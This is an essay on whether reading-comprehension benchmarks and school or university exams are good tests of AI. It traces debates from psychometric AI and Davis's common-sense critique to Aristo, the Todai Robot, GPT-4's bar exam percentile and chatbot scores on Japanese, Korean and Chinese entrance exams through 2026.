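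Programs overtook the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 in 2019, within about a year of its release. A program that passes the repaired test has done something its predecessors could not, and fewer narrow systems could have passed it, so the failures of 2017 are not grounds for dismissing every later success. Still, each repair removes only the shortcuts people have already noticed. RACE avoided answers copied from the passage, but BERT could use other patterns in the test.

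A better reason for confidence is that current models learn differently. The programs of 2016 to 2019 mostly trained on one part of a benchmark and were tested on another. If right answers tended to be longer than wrong ones, or if the last sentence was always a decoy, a program would learn to exploit the pattern from thousands of training questions. A general-purpose model can answer such questions with few examples or none, so it has much less chance to learn the quirks of one benchmark. This argument is weaker if the questions were in the model's training data, which is a real possibility for benchmarks that have been online for years.

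The old experiments are still worth running on new models because they take little effort. A high score without the passage, from any kind of model, would show that a benchmark can be passed without reading. Kaushik and Lipton suggested that anyone who publishes a reading test should report such scores. They suspected that researchers often leave them out because an embarrassing result makes a paper harder to publish.

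### Whole books

The passages in these benchmarks are short. Those in RACE average about 320 words, roughly a page, whereas someone reading a novel has to connect events hundreds of pages apart. The simplest test for long documents is to answer a question about a fact in one sentence hidden in a very long text. Word matching works well here too, because the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence.

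NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, removes the words that the question shares with the hidden sentence. In one item, the hidden sentence is about a character called Yuki, who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to supply the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 99.3% of such questions right in short texts but 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a quarter of a novel. GPT-4o had the necessary knowledge, since it could use it in short texts, but it was worse at finding the relevant sentence in a long text without matching words to guide it.

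NoCha, from 2024, tests comprehension of entire books. People who had read recently published novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical statements about them, with one true and one false statement in each pair. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly. This makes guessing much less useful, because a model that calls every plausible statement true gets no credit, and one that guesses randomly on each statement gets about a quarter of the pairs right. GPT-4o scored highest of the models in the original experiment, at 55.8%, on a task that readers of the books found easy. The models did better when a single sentence in the book was enough to judge the statements than when the answer depended on the whole story. They also often gave wrong explanations for correct judgements.

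These results are from models that are now several generations old. By 2025 some models could take in a million tokens at once, several times the length of most novels. Current models would very probably do much better on both tests, since they complete long programming jobs that involve keeping track of many files, which would be difficult if they lost details as easily as GPT-4o did. Programming is only indirect evidence about reading novels, though. A model working on code can search the files again whenever it needs a detail and run the program to check its understanding, while a reader judging whether a character was lying in chapter two has no similar test to run.

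An unpublished story would test this better, since no model can have seen it or any discussion of it in training. Examiners could write paired statements about the story, as NoCha's readers did, and test the model on them first without the story and then with it. Any improvement must then come from the text. Some of that improvement could still come from matching words in the statements to words in the story, so the statements would also have to avoid the story's wording.

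## The arguments for and against exams as tests of AI

Unlike most reading-comprehension benchmarks, exams are written for people rather than machines. Some AI researchers have argued that exams would also make good tests for machines, while others think that a test written for people will miss what machines find hard.

### Psychometric AI

The broadest proposal comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities with tests. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) argued that the tests psychologists had validated on people already gave a workable answer to the question of what intelligence is. In the simplest version of their definition, something is intelligent if and only if it excels at every established, validated test of intelligence. They then went beyond IQ tests, adding tests of creativity and mechanical ability, and required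 only "at least solid performance" on each. They called the attempt to build machines that meet this standard psychometric AI.

*Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, traces the idea to the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who complained in 1973 that psychologists studied many small pieces of the mind and never put the results together. One remedy he suggested was a single program that would take a whole intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The program would have to understand and carry out the instructions for each part, and the parts are very different. In one, the examiner asks questions such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. In another, the test-taker arranges blocks to match a pattern.

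Requiring good results on every test excludes narrow programs such as ANALOGY, which in the 1960s solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Bringsjord and Schimanski worked through the tests one at a time with a robot called PERI. In one block puzzle, the player must put four cubes together so that touching edges have the same colour. PERI solved it in seconds, whereas a clever person could take half an hour.

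PERI also shows the weakness of the approach. Psychologists use block puzzles because people who do well on them tend to do well at other things too. PERI followed a search procedure that its makers had written for such puzzles, so its speed didn't indicate any other ability. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar objection in the comments on *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), a post he wrote with Jared Wigmore. He said that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but that the programs that solved these analogies reasonably well had none of those abilities.

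Bringsjord and Schimanski wanted PERI eventually to pass tests it had never seen. Passing such tests would be much better evidence of intelligence, mainly because they would be new to the machine. The psychologists' work in validating the tests on people would add little to that evidence.

### The case for school exams

Other researchers chose exams that millions of students already take. In 2005 Brachman and colleagues suggested developing a program that could pass the SATs, which American universities use in admissions, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis notes in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014). (Clark and Etzioni credit the same report to Bayer and colleagues.)

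Clark and Etzioni made a detailed case for school exams in science and mathematics. They thought that an intelligent machine should at least be able to:

1. answer a wide variety of questions;
2. answer complex questions;
3. show common sense and knowledge of the world;
4. acquire new knowledge on a large scale.

They also listed practical requirements for a good test: it should be clearly measurable, have several levels of difficulty, resist tricks, be ambitious but realistic, and motivate researchers. They thought exams met all of these, provided the machine took each one exactly as written.

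Supporters of exams especially valued their range of difficulty. Some questions on New York's science exam for nine- and ten-year-olds need only a definition, such as the name for the movement of soil by wind or water (erosion). Others need a short inference, such as concluding that a girl eating an apple is taking in nutrients because apples contain nutrients and eating takes them in. A harder question asks pupils to choose the best surface for a roller-skating race from gravel, sand, blacktop and grass. A program that counts which words occur together gets this wrong because "grass" often appears near "race" and "sand" near "surface". Answering reliably requires knowledge that skates need a smooth surface and that blacktop is smooth.

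Even simple arithmetic questions can require understanding the situation they describe. If a school team won five games and lost three, it played eight. If John had eight balloons and lost two, he has six. The word "lost" goes with addition in the first question and subtraction in the second, so a program cannot rely on the word to choose the operation.

Exams do not directly test whether a machine can acquire new knowledge, but Clark and Etzioni argued that they test it indirectly. Nobody had managed to type in all the knowledge an exam requires, so a machine that passed would probably have had to learn it by reading. They were right about this, since the models that pass exams today learned mostly from text. They wanted exams to be one part of a set of tests that also covered conversation, vision, robotics and other abilities, and did not claim that passing exams would be sufficient for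 intelligence.

### What examiners leave out

Davis objected that examiners ask about what students find difficult, because a question that everyone answers correctly does not help to grade anyone. This works for people, since a student who can calculate how much gas a reaction produces almost certainly knows that liquid spills from a test tube held upside down. A machine might do the calculation without knowing about the spill, and the exam would not show this.

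Davis described the missing material as what "any fool knows". For example, a watermelon does not fit in a sandwich bag and cannot be folded to fit. People cannot see in the dark, but they can still feel things. Opening a window on a cold day makes a warm room colder. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) gives a real case in which Watson, the *Jeopardy!* champion, missed a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered.

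Davis sorted the 75 questions in a commercial practice paper for the SAT physics test to see how much everyday knowledge a real exam covers. The paper had merits as a test for machines, since it required 34 predictions and 28 questions needed no calculation. But only eight questions drew on knowledge of the real world, mostly in very minor ways. His standard was strict. He did not count a car that could just as well have been "a mass", or pulleys and blocks in their usual textbook roles.

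One of the eight questions asks which physical law helps explain how the disorder of a gas changes as it escapes from a soft-drink bottle. A reader who has never opened a bottle could still get the answer, the second law of thermodynamics, from the words "degree of disorder". The question that needed the most everyday knowledge describes a passenger in an aeroplane with the window shades down, who holds up a ring on a chain and sees it hang straight towards the floor. The student has to work out that the plane is either at rest or moving at a constant velocity, which takes some idea of what it is like to dangle a ring from a chain in a plane. Davis found nothing comparable in the other 74 questions.

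A program that got all eight questions wrong and the rest right would score 67 out of 75, or 89%. It could therefore get a very good mark on this test with hardly any knowledge of the everyday world.

Davis accepted that nearly all the questions on the New York exam for younger children involve the real world, but he complained that it covered basic physics poorly and that some questions rewarded the wrong thing. One question gives the noon temperature in a city on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees and asks for the temperature on the fifth. The expected answer is 54. Weather does not follow such a neat pattern, so a pupil who replied that the table does not give enough information would be right but would lose the mark. A program can get the mark by continuing the number sequence, without knowing what temperature is.

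Another question asks why a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the expected answer is that the smooth road has less friction. Davis considered the physics wrong, because riders need friction, as cycling on ice shows, and a rough road probably slows them down by bouncing them. Clark and Etzioni chose the same question as a good example, because answering it means imagining two situations and reasoning from smoothness to friction to speed. The question does require that kind of reasoning, but a machine that knew more physics would be more likely to be marked wrong.

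### Everyday knowledge in the background

Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test everyday knowledge even though they rarely ask about it directly. In one question, a student puts two identical plants in the same type and amount of soil and gives them the same amount of water. One plant stands near a sunny window and the other in a dark room. The pupil has to say whether the experiment tests how plants respond to light, air, water or soil. A pupil might reason as follows:

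1. A plant near a sunny window gets light.
2. A plant in a dark room gets none.
3. The soil and the water are the same for both plants.
4. An experiment tests the condition that differs, which here is light.

No examiner would ask whether a dark room contains light, but a pupil who did not know would be stuck. In another question, a student feels smooth objects in a bag without looking, and the pupil must say which property the student can identify. To choose shape over colour, the pupil has to know that people can feel an object's shape but need to look at it to see its colour. This is very close to Davis's own examples about seeing and feeling in the dark.

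A person would normally use everyday knowledge to answer the question about the two plants, but a program might get the mark without knowing what a window does. It could cross out "soil" and "water", which are described as the same for both plants, and then choose "light" over "air" because "light" often appears near "sunny" and "dark" in text.

An examiner could detect this by changing the question so that both plants spend the day near a sunny window and the night in a dark room, but one gets twice as much water. A program that relied on the words "sunny" and "dark" would still answer "light", although the correct answer is now "water".

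Davis later granted, in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People* (2015), that exams sometimes test everyday knowledge implicitly, but "only sporadically and with poor coverage". The two sides were also partly discussing different exams. Clark and Etzioni took both their examples from the children's exam, which Davis had largely exempted from this criticism, whereas his count of eight questions came from a physics exam for much older students. Most university exams are probably closer to the physics exam, because they mostly test specialised knowledge and take everyday knowledge for granted.

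### Questions that are easy for people

Davis proposed writing new tests that people would find easy and computers would find hard. He called them SQUABU, for "Science QUestions Appraising Basic Understanding". One version was for ten-year-olds and covered only what schools do not teach because it is too obvious. The other was for students who had finished high-school physics, and combined science with common sense. He looked for questions that a program could not answer by finding a sentence on the web:

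| Question | Why he expected it to be hard for a program |
|---|---|
| Can you fold a watermelon? | Nobody bothers to write down that it is impossible |
| A farmer who died more than 200 years ago had a dozen horses. Are any still alive? | The program must combine the lifespan of a horse with the fact that the horses were alive when he owned them |
| Did Mary's canary have ancestors who were alive in 1750? | The answer is yes, but the number of generations is unknown |
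| George spills a little bleach into his milk. Can he drink the milk if he avoids swallowing the bleach? | The program must know that bleach is still dangerous when diluted and that mixed liquids are hard to separate |
| In an experiment that collects gas in a glass beaker, what would change if the equipment were steel? | The chemistry stays the same, but the experimenter cannot see the gas to measure it |

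Davis also included scenarios that were pointless but possible, such as putting a tomato on top of a watermelon. Otherwise a program could learn to answer "impossible" every time. He insisted that the questions be easy for people because researchers might otherwise demand that machines do something nobody can. He was confident that the questions for children were easy enough, but less sure that high-school students would do as well as they should on theirs.

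People have to write these questions by hand, so the questions are open to the bias Clark and Etzioni warned about, in which authors test their own idea of common sense. Davis admitted that AI researchers have a conflict of interest when they set their own tests, but he expected exams made for people to distort the results more. Exam boards have to be fair to students, follow a curriculum and keep the difficulty constant from year to year. Davis saw no reason for AI researchers to accept these restrictions.

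In his view, the one serious advantage of exams was that the public understands them. This could also mislead people. In 2013 Ohlsson and colleagues gave an IQ test for young children to a system based on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and titled their paper "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System". Headlines soon appeared about an AI as smart as a four-year-old. Davis pointed out that a four-year-old can chat, make up stories and learn language very quickly, and that ConceptNet could do none of these things. Ohlsson's group later chose a title that mentioned only the system's performance on the test.

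Akpan (2024) made a similar but more cautious inference in *Have We Reached AGI?*, which compared language models' scores on educational benchmarks with the average education and literacy of Americans. The paper concluded that the scores indicated "substantial progress toward AGI", but added that broader tests would be needed to establish true AGI. The strength of this evidence depends on whether machines that do well on exams also have the everyday knowledge of people who do well on them.

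### Whether everyday knowledge followed

In 2015 Davis knew of no program that could determine whether a watermelon folds. He said he would not be very surprised if programs could solve problems like the one about the horses within ten years. General-purpose models now answer both questions easily, so his guess about the timing was good.

He was less successful in predicting what would be difficult. He expected programs to struggle with facts too obvious for anyone to write down, but models trained mostly on text have picked up a great many of them. Metro US's *Top AI system 'only at preschool level'* quotes Goertzel as saying that AI would have to learn common sense by controlling a robot. Today's chatbots acquired much of it without a body, presumably because ordinary writing often describes everyday events, such as people opening windows or spilling milk, even if nobody explains the consequences.

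Correct answers to Davis's questions are weak evidence because he published the questions more than ten years ago, so they may be in the training data. *BrainBench* (2026) is a newer set of 100 commonsense brainteasers in 20 categories, each aimed at a particular kind of language model error. The best of eight leading models answered 80.3% correctly, although the questions are supposed to be trivially easy for people. The average in the hardest categories was 40%. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to rules of thumb that work in most situations but fail in unusual ones, rather than to a lack of knowledge. The imagined program that answered "light" whenever it found "sunny" and "dark" relies on the same kind of rule.

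The questions target known weaknesses, so the score does not mean that models get a fifth of all everyday questions wrong. The results date from March 2026, before OpenAI's Astra, and newer models may well do better.

People can also find "common sense" questions hard. *SCoRE* (2025), a benchmark of longer chains of commonsense reasoning, tested people on its questions about social relationships. They got 98.6% of the easy ones and 96.3% of the medium ones right, but only 44.6% of the hard ones, which involved working out Chinese family relationships. A machine that fails those hard questions may have as much common sense as most people. Researchers therefore need a human baseline even for questions that look obvious.

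General-purpose models became good at exams and gained everyday knowledge together, probably because both came from training on enormous amounts of text. Preparing a program for exams was not enough on its own to give it everyday knowledge. Aristo was already doing well on multiple-choice science questions around the time Davis knew of no program that could handle the watermelon example. A good exam mark is therefore better evidence of everyday knowledge in a general-purpose model than in a program built for exams.

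Even for general-purpose models, an exam mark does not show what a model still can't do. GPT-5 got nearly full marks for general knowledge in 2025, but several months later the best model in *BrainBench* still missed about one easy question in five. Davis's own examples have become easy for models, but he was right that researchers have to ask everyday questions separately from exams.

### Earning a degree

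Goertzel suggested a much more demanding test than university exams. *What is AGI?* (2013), by the AI research institute MIRI, quotes a 2012 version of his "robot college student test", in which a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do, and get its degree. Goertzel and Wigmore add that the university must judge the robot exactly as it would a human student. MIRI ranked this test as probably harder than making coffee in an unfamiliar house, but easier than being able to do economically important jobs in general.

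The student test avoids several weaknesses of exams. A degree takes years and covers many courses, and nobody can list in advance everything a student will have to do. The student has to learn new material, remember it the following term and work with other people. GPT-5, which could not store new long-term memories, would have had trouble with the student test even if it could pass every exam.

A degree also tests some of what Davis found missing from exams. Chemistry examiners do not ask which way up to hold a test tube, but a student must know this to do laboratory work safely. Far fewer narrow systems could earn a degree than pass an exam, so a degree would be stronger evidence of general intelligence.

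Although Goertzel thought that earning a degree would be a good sign of AGI, he distrusted easier tests of progress towards it. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) called measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic" than measures of the final goal. Goertzel and Wigmore gave a possible reason. If general intelligence needs ten components working together, a system with eight of them might be badly impaired, and one with six might be able to do hardly anything. For any given task, engineers could build a simple special-purpose program that did better than the unfinished system. A test such as a primary-school reading course would then favour the special-purpose program, even though the unfinished system was closer to AGI.

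They presented this as a hypothesis, and later events do not support it well. By Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, GPT-5 was only a little over halfway to AGI, yet it was far better at school subjects than Aristo, which researchers had built for school exams. Evidently, a partly general system can beat a narrow one. Someone who thinks language models are not on the way to AGI could still defend the hypothesis, but would have to explain why these models do well at so many different tasks.

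Universities have already admitted a few machines. Axios' *This robot went to college* describes a robot called Bina48 that took part in a university course, partly to help students get to know AI without fear. According to Supercar Blondie's *This is the first AI in the world to be enrolled*, an AI called Flynn submitted a portfolio, passed an aptitude test and an interview, and joined a digital art programme in Vienna, where it attends lectures and receives grades. Flynn is partly an art project. Neither machine has come close to passing Goertzel's test, which requires completing a whole degree on the same terms as other students.

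Experiments with coursework give more evidence about how hard the academic part would be. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) tested models on questions from 50 university courses. With multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 reached a pass mark of 50% in 89% of the courses, but a pass mark of 70% in only 38%. With open-answer questions, it reached 50% in 77% of the courses.

Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, had ChatGPT do all 115 pieces of work in a semester-long engineering course with as little human effort as possible. It averaged 82.24%, a B, just below the class average of 84.99%. It did best on structured assignments and worst on open-ended projects, where the student has to decide what to do as well as how to do it.

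The course covered control systems, the engineering of self-regulating devices. ChatGPT needed a person to give it the assignments. Newer models can manage long jobs with much less help, so they could probably do more of a student's work. To earn a degree, they would still have to do this across dozens of courses. A fully online degree would be the easiest to attempt, but it would leave out much of the practical work, which requires common-sense knowledge.

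## How machines came to pass university exams

Machines that passed exams have often taken only part of them. Developers have left out diagrams or essays, had people annotate the questions, and marked some of the answers themselves. These details matter most for older results, because the programs of the time could not have taken a whole exam.

### Aristo and the New York science exams

Aristo, which had averaged 75% on fourth-grade science questions, scored 91.6% on New York's eighth-grade exam in 2019 and 83.5% on the questions for the last year of high school. These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Aristo's developers at the Allen Institute gave it the questions exactly as written and checked its answers against the official key. Nearly half of the eighth-grade exam consists of questions that involve a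 diagram and need a written answer, which Aristo did not attempt.

Aristo combined the answers of eight programs. The older ones looked for a sentence that stated the answer, or linked facts stored in tables. Aristo's score rose from roughly 60% to over 90% in three years, mostly because of language models such as BERT. Aristo searched a large collection of text for sentences related to each answer option. A language model trained on RACE and thousands of science questions then scored each option, and Aristo chose the highest-scoring one.

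This method could fail even when the search found the right information. Aristo found several sentences giving the Moon's orbit as about 27.3 days, but when the options were 7, 30, 90 and 365 days, it chose 365. It also scored each option separately, so it was poor at comparisons. Asked which object would most likely float, it found a sentence about a rubber ball that might float and chose the rubber ball over a table tennis ball.

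Still, Aristo did not rely only on quirks in the answer options. A version that saw only the options scored 38%, when guessing gives 25%. The full program did just as well on exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began. It usually changed its answer correctly when its developers replaced "increase" with "decrease" in a question. But it got only 6% right on a simple counting test, with questions such as how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk. A pupil who scored over 90% in science would find that trivial. Aristo had never trained on such questions, and with training it learned to answer them almost perfectly. General-purpose models now answer them without special training, and can read diagrams too.

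### The Todai Robot

Japan's National Institute of Informatics set a harder goal in 2011. Its Todai Robot project, led by Noriko Arai, aimed to build software that would get a high score on the national admissions test by 2016 and pass the University of Tokyo's own exam in 2021. ("Todai" is short for the university's name.) More than half a million school-leavers took the multiple-choice national test each year. The university's exam required written answers. In *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (NII Today, 2013), one of the project's directors said that a primary-school exam would be harder for a computer because it relies more on common sense.

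The researchers used a different method for each subject. In mathematics, the software translated the problem into a formula and passed it to an algebra program. Suppose a question asks for which values of *b* the equation *x*² + *bx* + 1 = 0 has a real solution. The translation is "there is a real number *x* such that *x*² + *bx* + 1 = 0". A technique called quantifier elimination turns this into an equivalent formula without *x*, which is *b*² − 4 ≥ 0, so *b* must be at least 2 or at most −2. Arai and Matsuzaki (2014) explain in *The impact of A.I. on education* that translation was a serious obstacle because translating word by word often produced formulas too long for the algebra program to handle.

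In physics, the software simulated the situation, such as a weight on a spring, and chose the option closest to the result. History was harder than it looks, because most questions require judging whether a statement is true, and the textbook rarely uses the same words. For example, the statement that Yasunari Kawabata wrote *Snow Country* follows from a sentence saying that he won the Nobel Prize in Literature for the novel, but not from one saying that he criticised it. A search engine finds both sentences but cannot determine which one supports the statement.

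The history program also needed everyday knowledge. Arai told the Government of Japan (2016) that a world history score of 76, 30 points above average, owed much to several thousand common-sense examples the team supplied. One was that people cannot bring about events after their death. This supports Clark and Etzioni's view that exams indirectly test everyday knowledge, although here people had typed that knowledge in.

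In 2013 the software took a mock national test from a cram school, with the structure of each paper annotated by hand. It scored 387 out of 900, below the students' average of 459.5. The cram school estimated that this would still be enough for 404 of Japan's 744 private universities. By 2016 the software was well above average, as Arai and Ozaki (2017), in *Cultivating Human Resources for the Era of Digitalization*, report:

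| Subject (mock national test, 2016) | Todai Robot | Students' average | T-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World history | 77/100 | 44.8 | 66.3 |
| Physics | 62/100 | 45.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, first paper | 70/100 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics, second paper | 59/100 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Japanese history | 52/100 | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| English, written | 95/200 | 92.9 | 50.5 |
| Japanese | 96/200 | 96.8 | 49.7 |
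| English, listening | 14/50 | 26.3 | 36.2 |
| Total | 525/950 | 437.8 | 57.1 |

The average T-score is 50, and each standard deviation above it adds ten points. The software's total of 57.1 put it in the top quarter of candidates. The University of Tokyo admits about the top 0.5%, which corresponds to a T-score of around 76 if scores follow a bell curve.

The software did reach 76.2 in one subject, mathematics. On a mock version of the university's own mathematics exam for science applicants, it solved four of the six problems completely and scored 80 out of 120. According to Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project, it did everything automatically once someone had entered the text. In physics, people still helped set up the simulations. A 76.2 here is better than the same score on the national mock test, because most of the 1,168 people who took the mathematics exam were aiming for the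 University of Tokyo, while the national test drew more than 100,000 students of all levels.

### Why it stalled, and how well pupils read

The lowest T-scores in the table are in the two language subjects. Arai and Ozaki concluded that the methods of the time could not produce software that understands what someone means, because no mathematical theory of meaning existed. They thought progress would have to come from mathematicians, not from better hardware or more AI engineering. Still, the software could write a 600-character history essay about as well as human candidates by joining sentences it found in textbooks and Wikipedia.

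Arai then asked how three-quarters of candidates could do worse than software that did not understand the questions. She suspected that many pupils also read superficially. *Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Basic Language Skills in Comparison to Machines* (Arai, Todo and colleagues, 2017) describes a test built mostly from single sentences in school textbooks. Some questions are about grammar, such as what a pronoun refers to. Others ask pupils to draw an inference, choose the picture that matches a sentence, or apply a definition.

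In one grammar question, a sentence lists the regions to which Buddhism, Christianity and Islam spread, and pupils have to say which religion spread to Oceania. The sentence contains the answer, Christianity. At six junior high schools, 61% of seventh-graders, 52% of eighth-graders and 68% of ninth-graders answered correctly. A standard program for analysing Japanese grammar also answered correctly. It got 66% of all the grammar questions of this type right, slightly better than the average eighth-grader and slightly worse than the average ninth-grader.

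Pupils found it harder to connect a sentence to a picture. Only 28% of eighth-graders could pick the right image for a sentence about a circle, the origin and a tangent, although they had learned these words the year before. The schools were in a city that does well on national tests, so the pupils were not unusually weak.

The most striking claim, that two-thirds of seventh-graders did no better than guessing on logical inference, probably overstates the problem. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would get about a third right, but the seventh-graders averaged 55%. Pupils had only four minutes for each type of question, and a test that short cannot reliably distinguish a moderately good reader from someone guessing. With ten questions, for example, a pupil would need seven correct answers to pass the usual statistical test for doing better than guessing, and one who can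 normally answer 60% would fall short more than half the time. The low scores on individual questions are better evidence that many pupils misread their textbooks.

Arai and Ozaki cite similar evidence from universities. In a survey of more than 5,000 students, fewer than 20% could properly explain why an odd number plus an even number is always odd. If people can pass school exams with such gaps, examiners cannot assume that even human candidates understand the material.

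Arai's forecast about machines was soon cast into doubt. In 2019 the project's English team scored 185 out of 200 on the written part of that year's national test, a T-score of 64.1, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. The team left out the listening paper and used XLNet, a language model first trained on a large amount of text, which scored 154 without the team's additional methods.

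One of those methods dealt with questions that ask which sentence does not belong in a passage. There were few past examples, so the team reordered the sentences in ordinary texts and trained the model on the results. On 15 such questions from three years of exams, the number of correct answers rose from 6 to 15. The team achieved this without a mathematical theory of meaning. Its software still had difficulty with leaflets, charts and everyday conversations.

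### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a table of results from dozens of exams. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which law graduates in much of the United States take to qualify as lawyers. This was above the pass mark in every state that used the exam. Its results on other exams were uneven. On the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit, it got the top grade of 5 in biology but only a 2 in English literature.

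Aristo and the Todai Robot used separate methods for different kinds of question, but GPT-4 took all these exams as a single general-purpose model. Its place in the top 10% of bar exam candidates attracted the most attention. The University of Tokyo teaching slides *生成 AI の性能* ("The Performance of Generative AI"; 吉田, 2026) still list that result as a milestone.

That ranking depended on an unusual comparison group. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, showed in 2024 that it came from people who took the exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing the previous July, and they score well below other candidates. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the group:

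| People compared with GPT-4 | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4 did better than most bar exam candidates but was about average among those who went on to qualify, and its essays were worse than most of theirs. The essay marks were also uncertain, because the researchers who gave GPT-4 the exam did not have official bar examiners grade the essays. None of this affects whether GPT-4 passed, because the pass mark was fixed beforehand, but the choice of comparison group can change a percentile by 40 points.

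### Japan's entrance exams, 2024 to 2026

LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, has tested chatbots on the University of Tokyo's entrance exams every year since 2024. GPT-4 scored below the lowest passing mark in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, passed for the first time.

Applicants first take the Common Test, which replaced the national test that the Todai Robot attempted. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that in January 2026 ChatGPT got 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine. Its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese. LifePrompt blocked its access to search engines. ChatGPT also averaged 97% on the subjects that applicants to one of the university's humanities programmes usually choose, up from 66% in 2024 and 91% in 2025. The cram school chain Kawaijuku estimated that an applicant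 with 89% would have an even chance of getting into that programme, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026).

The university's own papers are a harder test because they require written answers. LifePrompt gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking as images, which kept the formulas and diagrams intact, and teachers from Kawaijuku marked the written answers. With the Common Test included, ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 in science, while the best successful applicant to the most competitive science programme, which leads to medicine, scored 453. In humanities, ChatGPT scored 452 and the best successful applicant scored 434. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* reports that ChatGPT also beat the top applicants to Kyoto University's law and medical faculties.

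The best human score varies from year to year, and ChatGPT's lead is more secure in science than in humanities. Its science score of 503 is well above those of the top applicants to medicine's feeder programme, who got 473 in 2025 and 464 in 2024 (University of Tokyo, 2025). In humanities, the best applicants in those years scored about 439 and 442, so ChatGPT would have led them by only 10 to 13 points.

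In humanities, ChatGPT also did worse on the written papers than on the Common Test, which its total doesn't show. The university converts the Common Test to 110 points and gives its own papers the other 440. If ChatGPT got 97% of the 110 points, its other 345 points came from the written papers, about 78% of the marks available. Its worst result was 25% in world history. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that the teachers thought it had the knowledge but connected its points poorly, and that they took off marks for answers that were too long.

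Other models generally did not share this weakness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 80% in world history on the same exam and scored higher than ChatGPT in the humanities overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got the best mark in Japanese history, and it too passed in every programme at the university. World history had been the Todai Robot's best subject, although mostly on multiple-choice questions.

Progress was fastest in mathematics. On the paper for science applicants, ChatGPT went from 38 marks out of 120 in 2025 to full marks in 2026, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026). Kawaijuku's teachers, who marked both years' papers, said the 2025 answers lost marks for mistakes and missing steps in the explanations, while the 2026 answers were much closer to model answers.

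ChatGPT read the questions from a picture, chose the method and wrote out the reasoning, all steps at which the Todai Robot had failed. Satoshi Kurihara, the head of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that high marks were only natural for AI, just as calculators are faster and more accurate than people at arithmetic. But a person has to decide which numbers to enter into a calculator, while ChatGPT chose how to solve the questions itself.

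### Korea and China

South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test has become too easy to show much difference between leading models. The Korea Times' *GPT-6 Astra aces Korean college entrance exam* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to score a perfect 450 on the previous November's exam. The exam covered Korean, English, mathematics, Korean history and four other subjects, and the models took it without internet access. The next four models scored between 445 and 448.5. Since the questions and answers had been public for months, the models might have seen them in training.

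A test on the next exam, in November 2026, largely avoided that problem because the questions were new. A reporter gave three chatbots the English and mathematics papers, without the English listening questions, and compared their answers with the official key. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 questions right, in less than five minutes by its own estimate. It could run code and used it to check two probability answers.

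The free services were less reliable, according to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026). Perplexity answered 71 of the 74 questions correctly and skipped two because it could not read a chart and a graph in the files. ChatGPT's free version got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, mostly because it left 12 answers unconfirmed. Another version of ChatGPT outscored every applicant to the University of Tokyo, so a result is only meaningful when reported with the model and its settings.

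Scores on the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, rose quickly. In 2024 the Shanghai AI Lab gave seven chatbots the papers in three subjects, and teachers marked the answers by hand without knowing that machines had written them. Yicai Global's *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China's College Entrance Math Test* reports that the best total was 303 out of 420, and that every chatbot failed mathematics, with no mark above 75 out of 150. A year later ByteDance tested its Doubao model on a full set of subjects, and the model scored 683 in liberal arts and 648 in science, out of 750. AI在线's *Dou Bao AI's Gaokao Score Reaches the Threshold for Tsinghua and Peking* says these scores met the standard for China's two most prestigious universities.

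### Courses and coursework

Entrance exams mostly cover school subjects, but several studies have tested models on university work, including the study of 50 courses by researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question in eight ways, such as asking it to reason step by step or to criticise its own first answer. GPT-4 was right 65.8% of the time on average, but at least one of the eight attempts was correct for 85.1% of the questions. The higher figure shows that GPT-4 could often produce a correct answer that it failed to give on a single try, but it is not a fair exam score, because a student would need to know which attempt to hand in.

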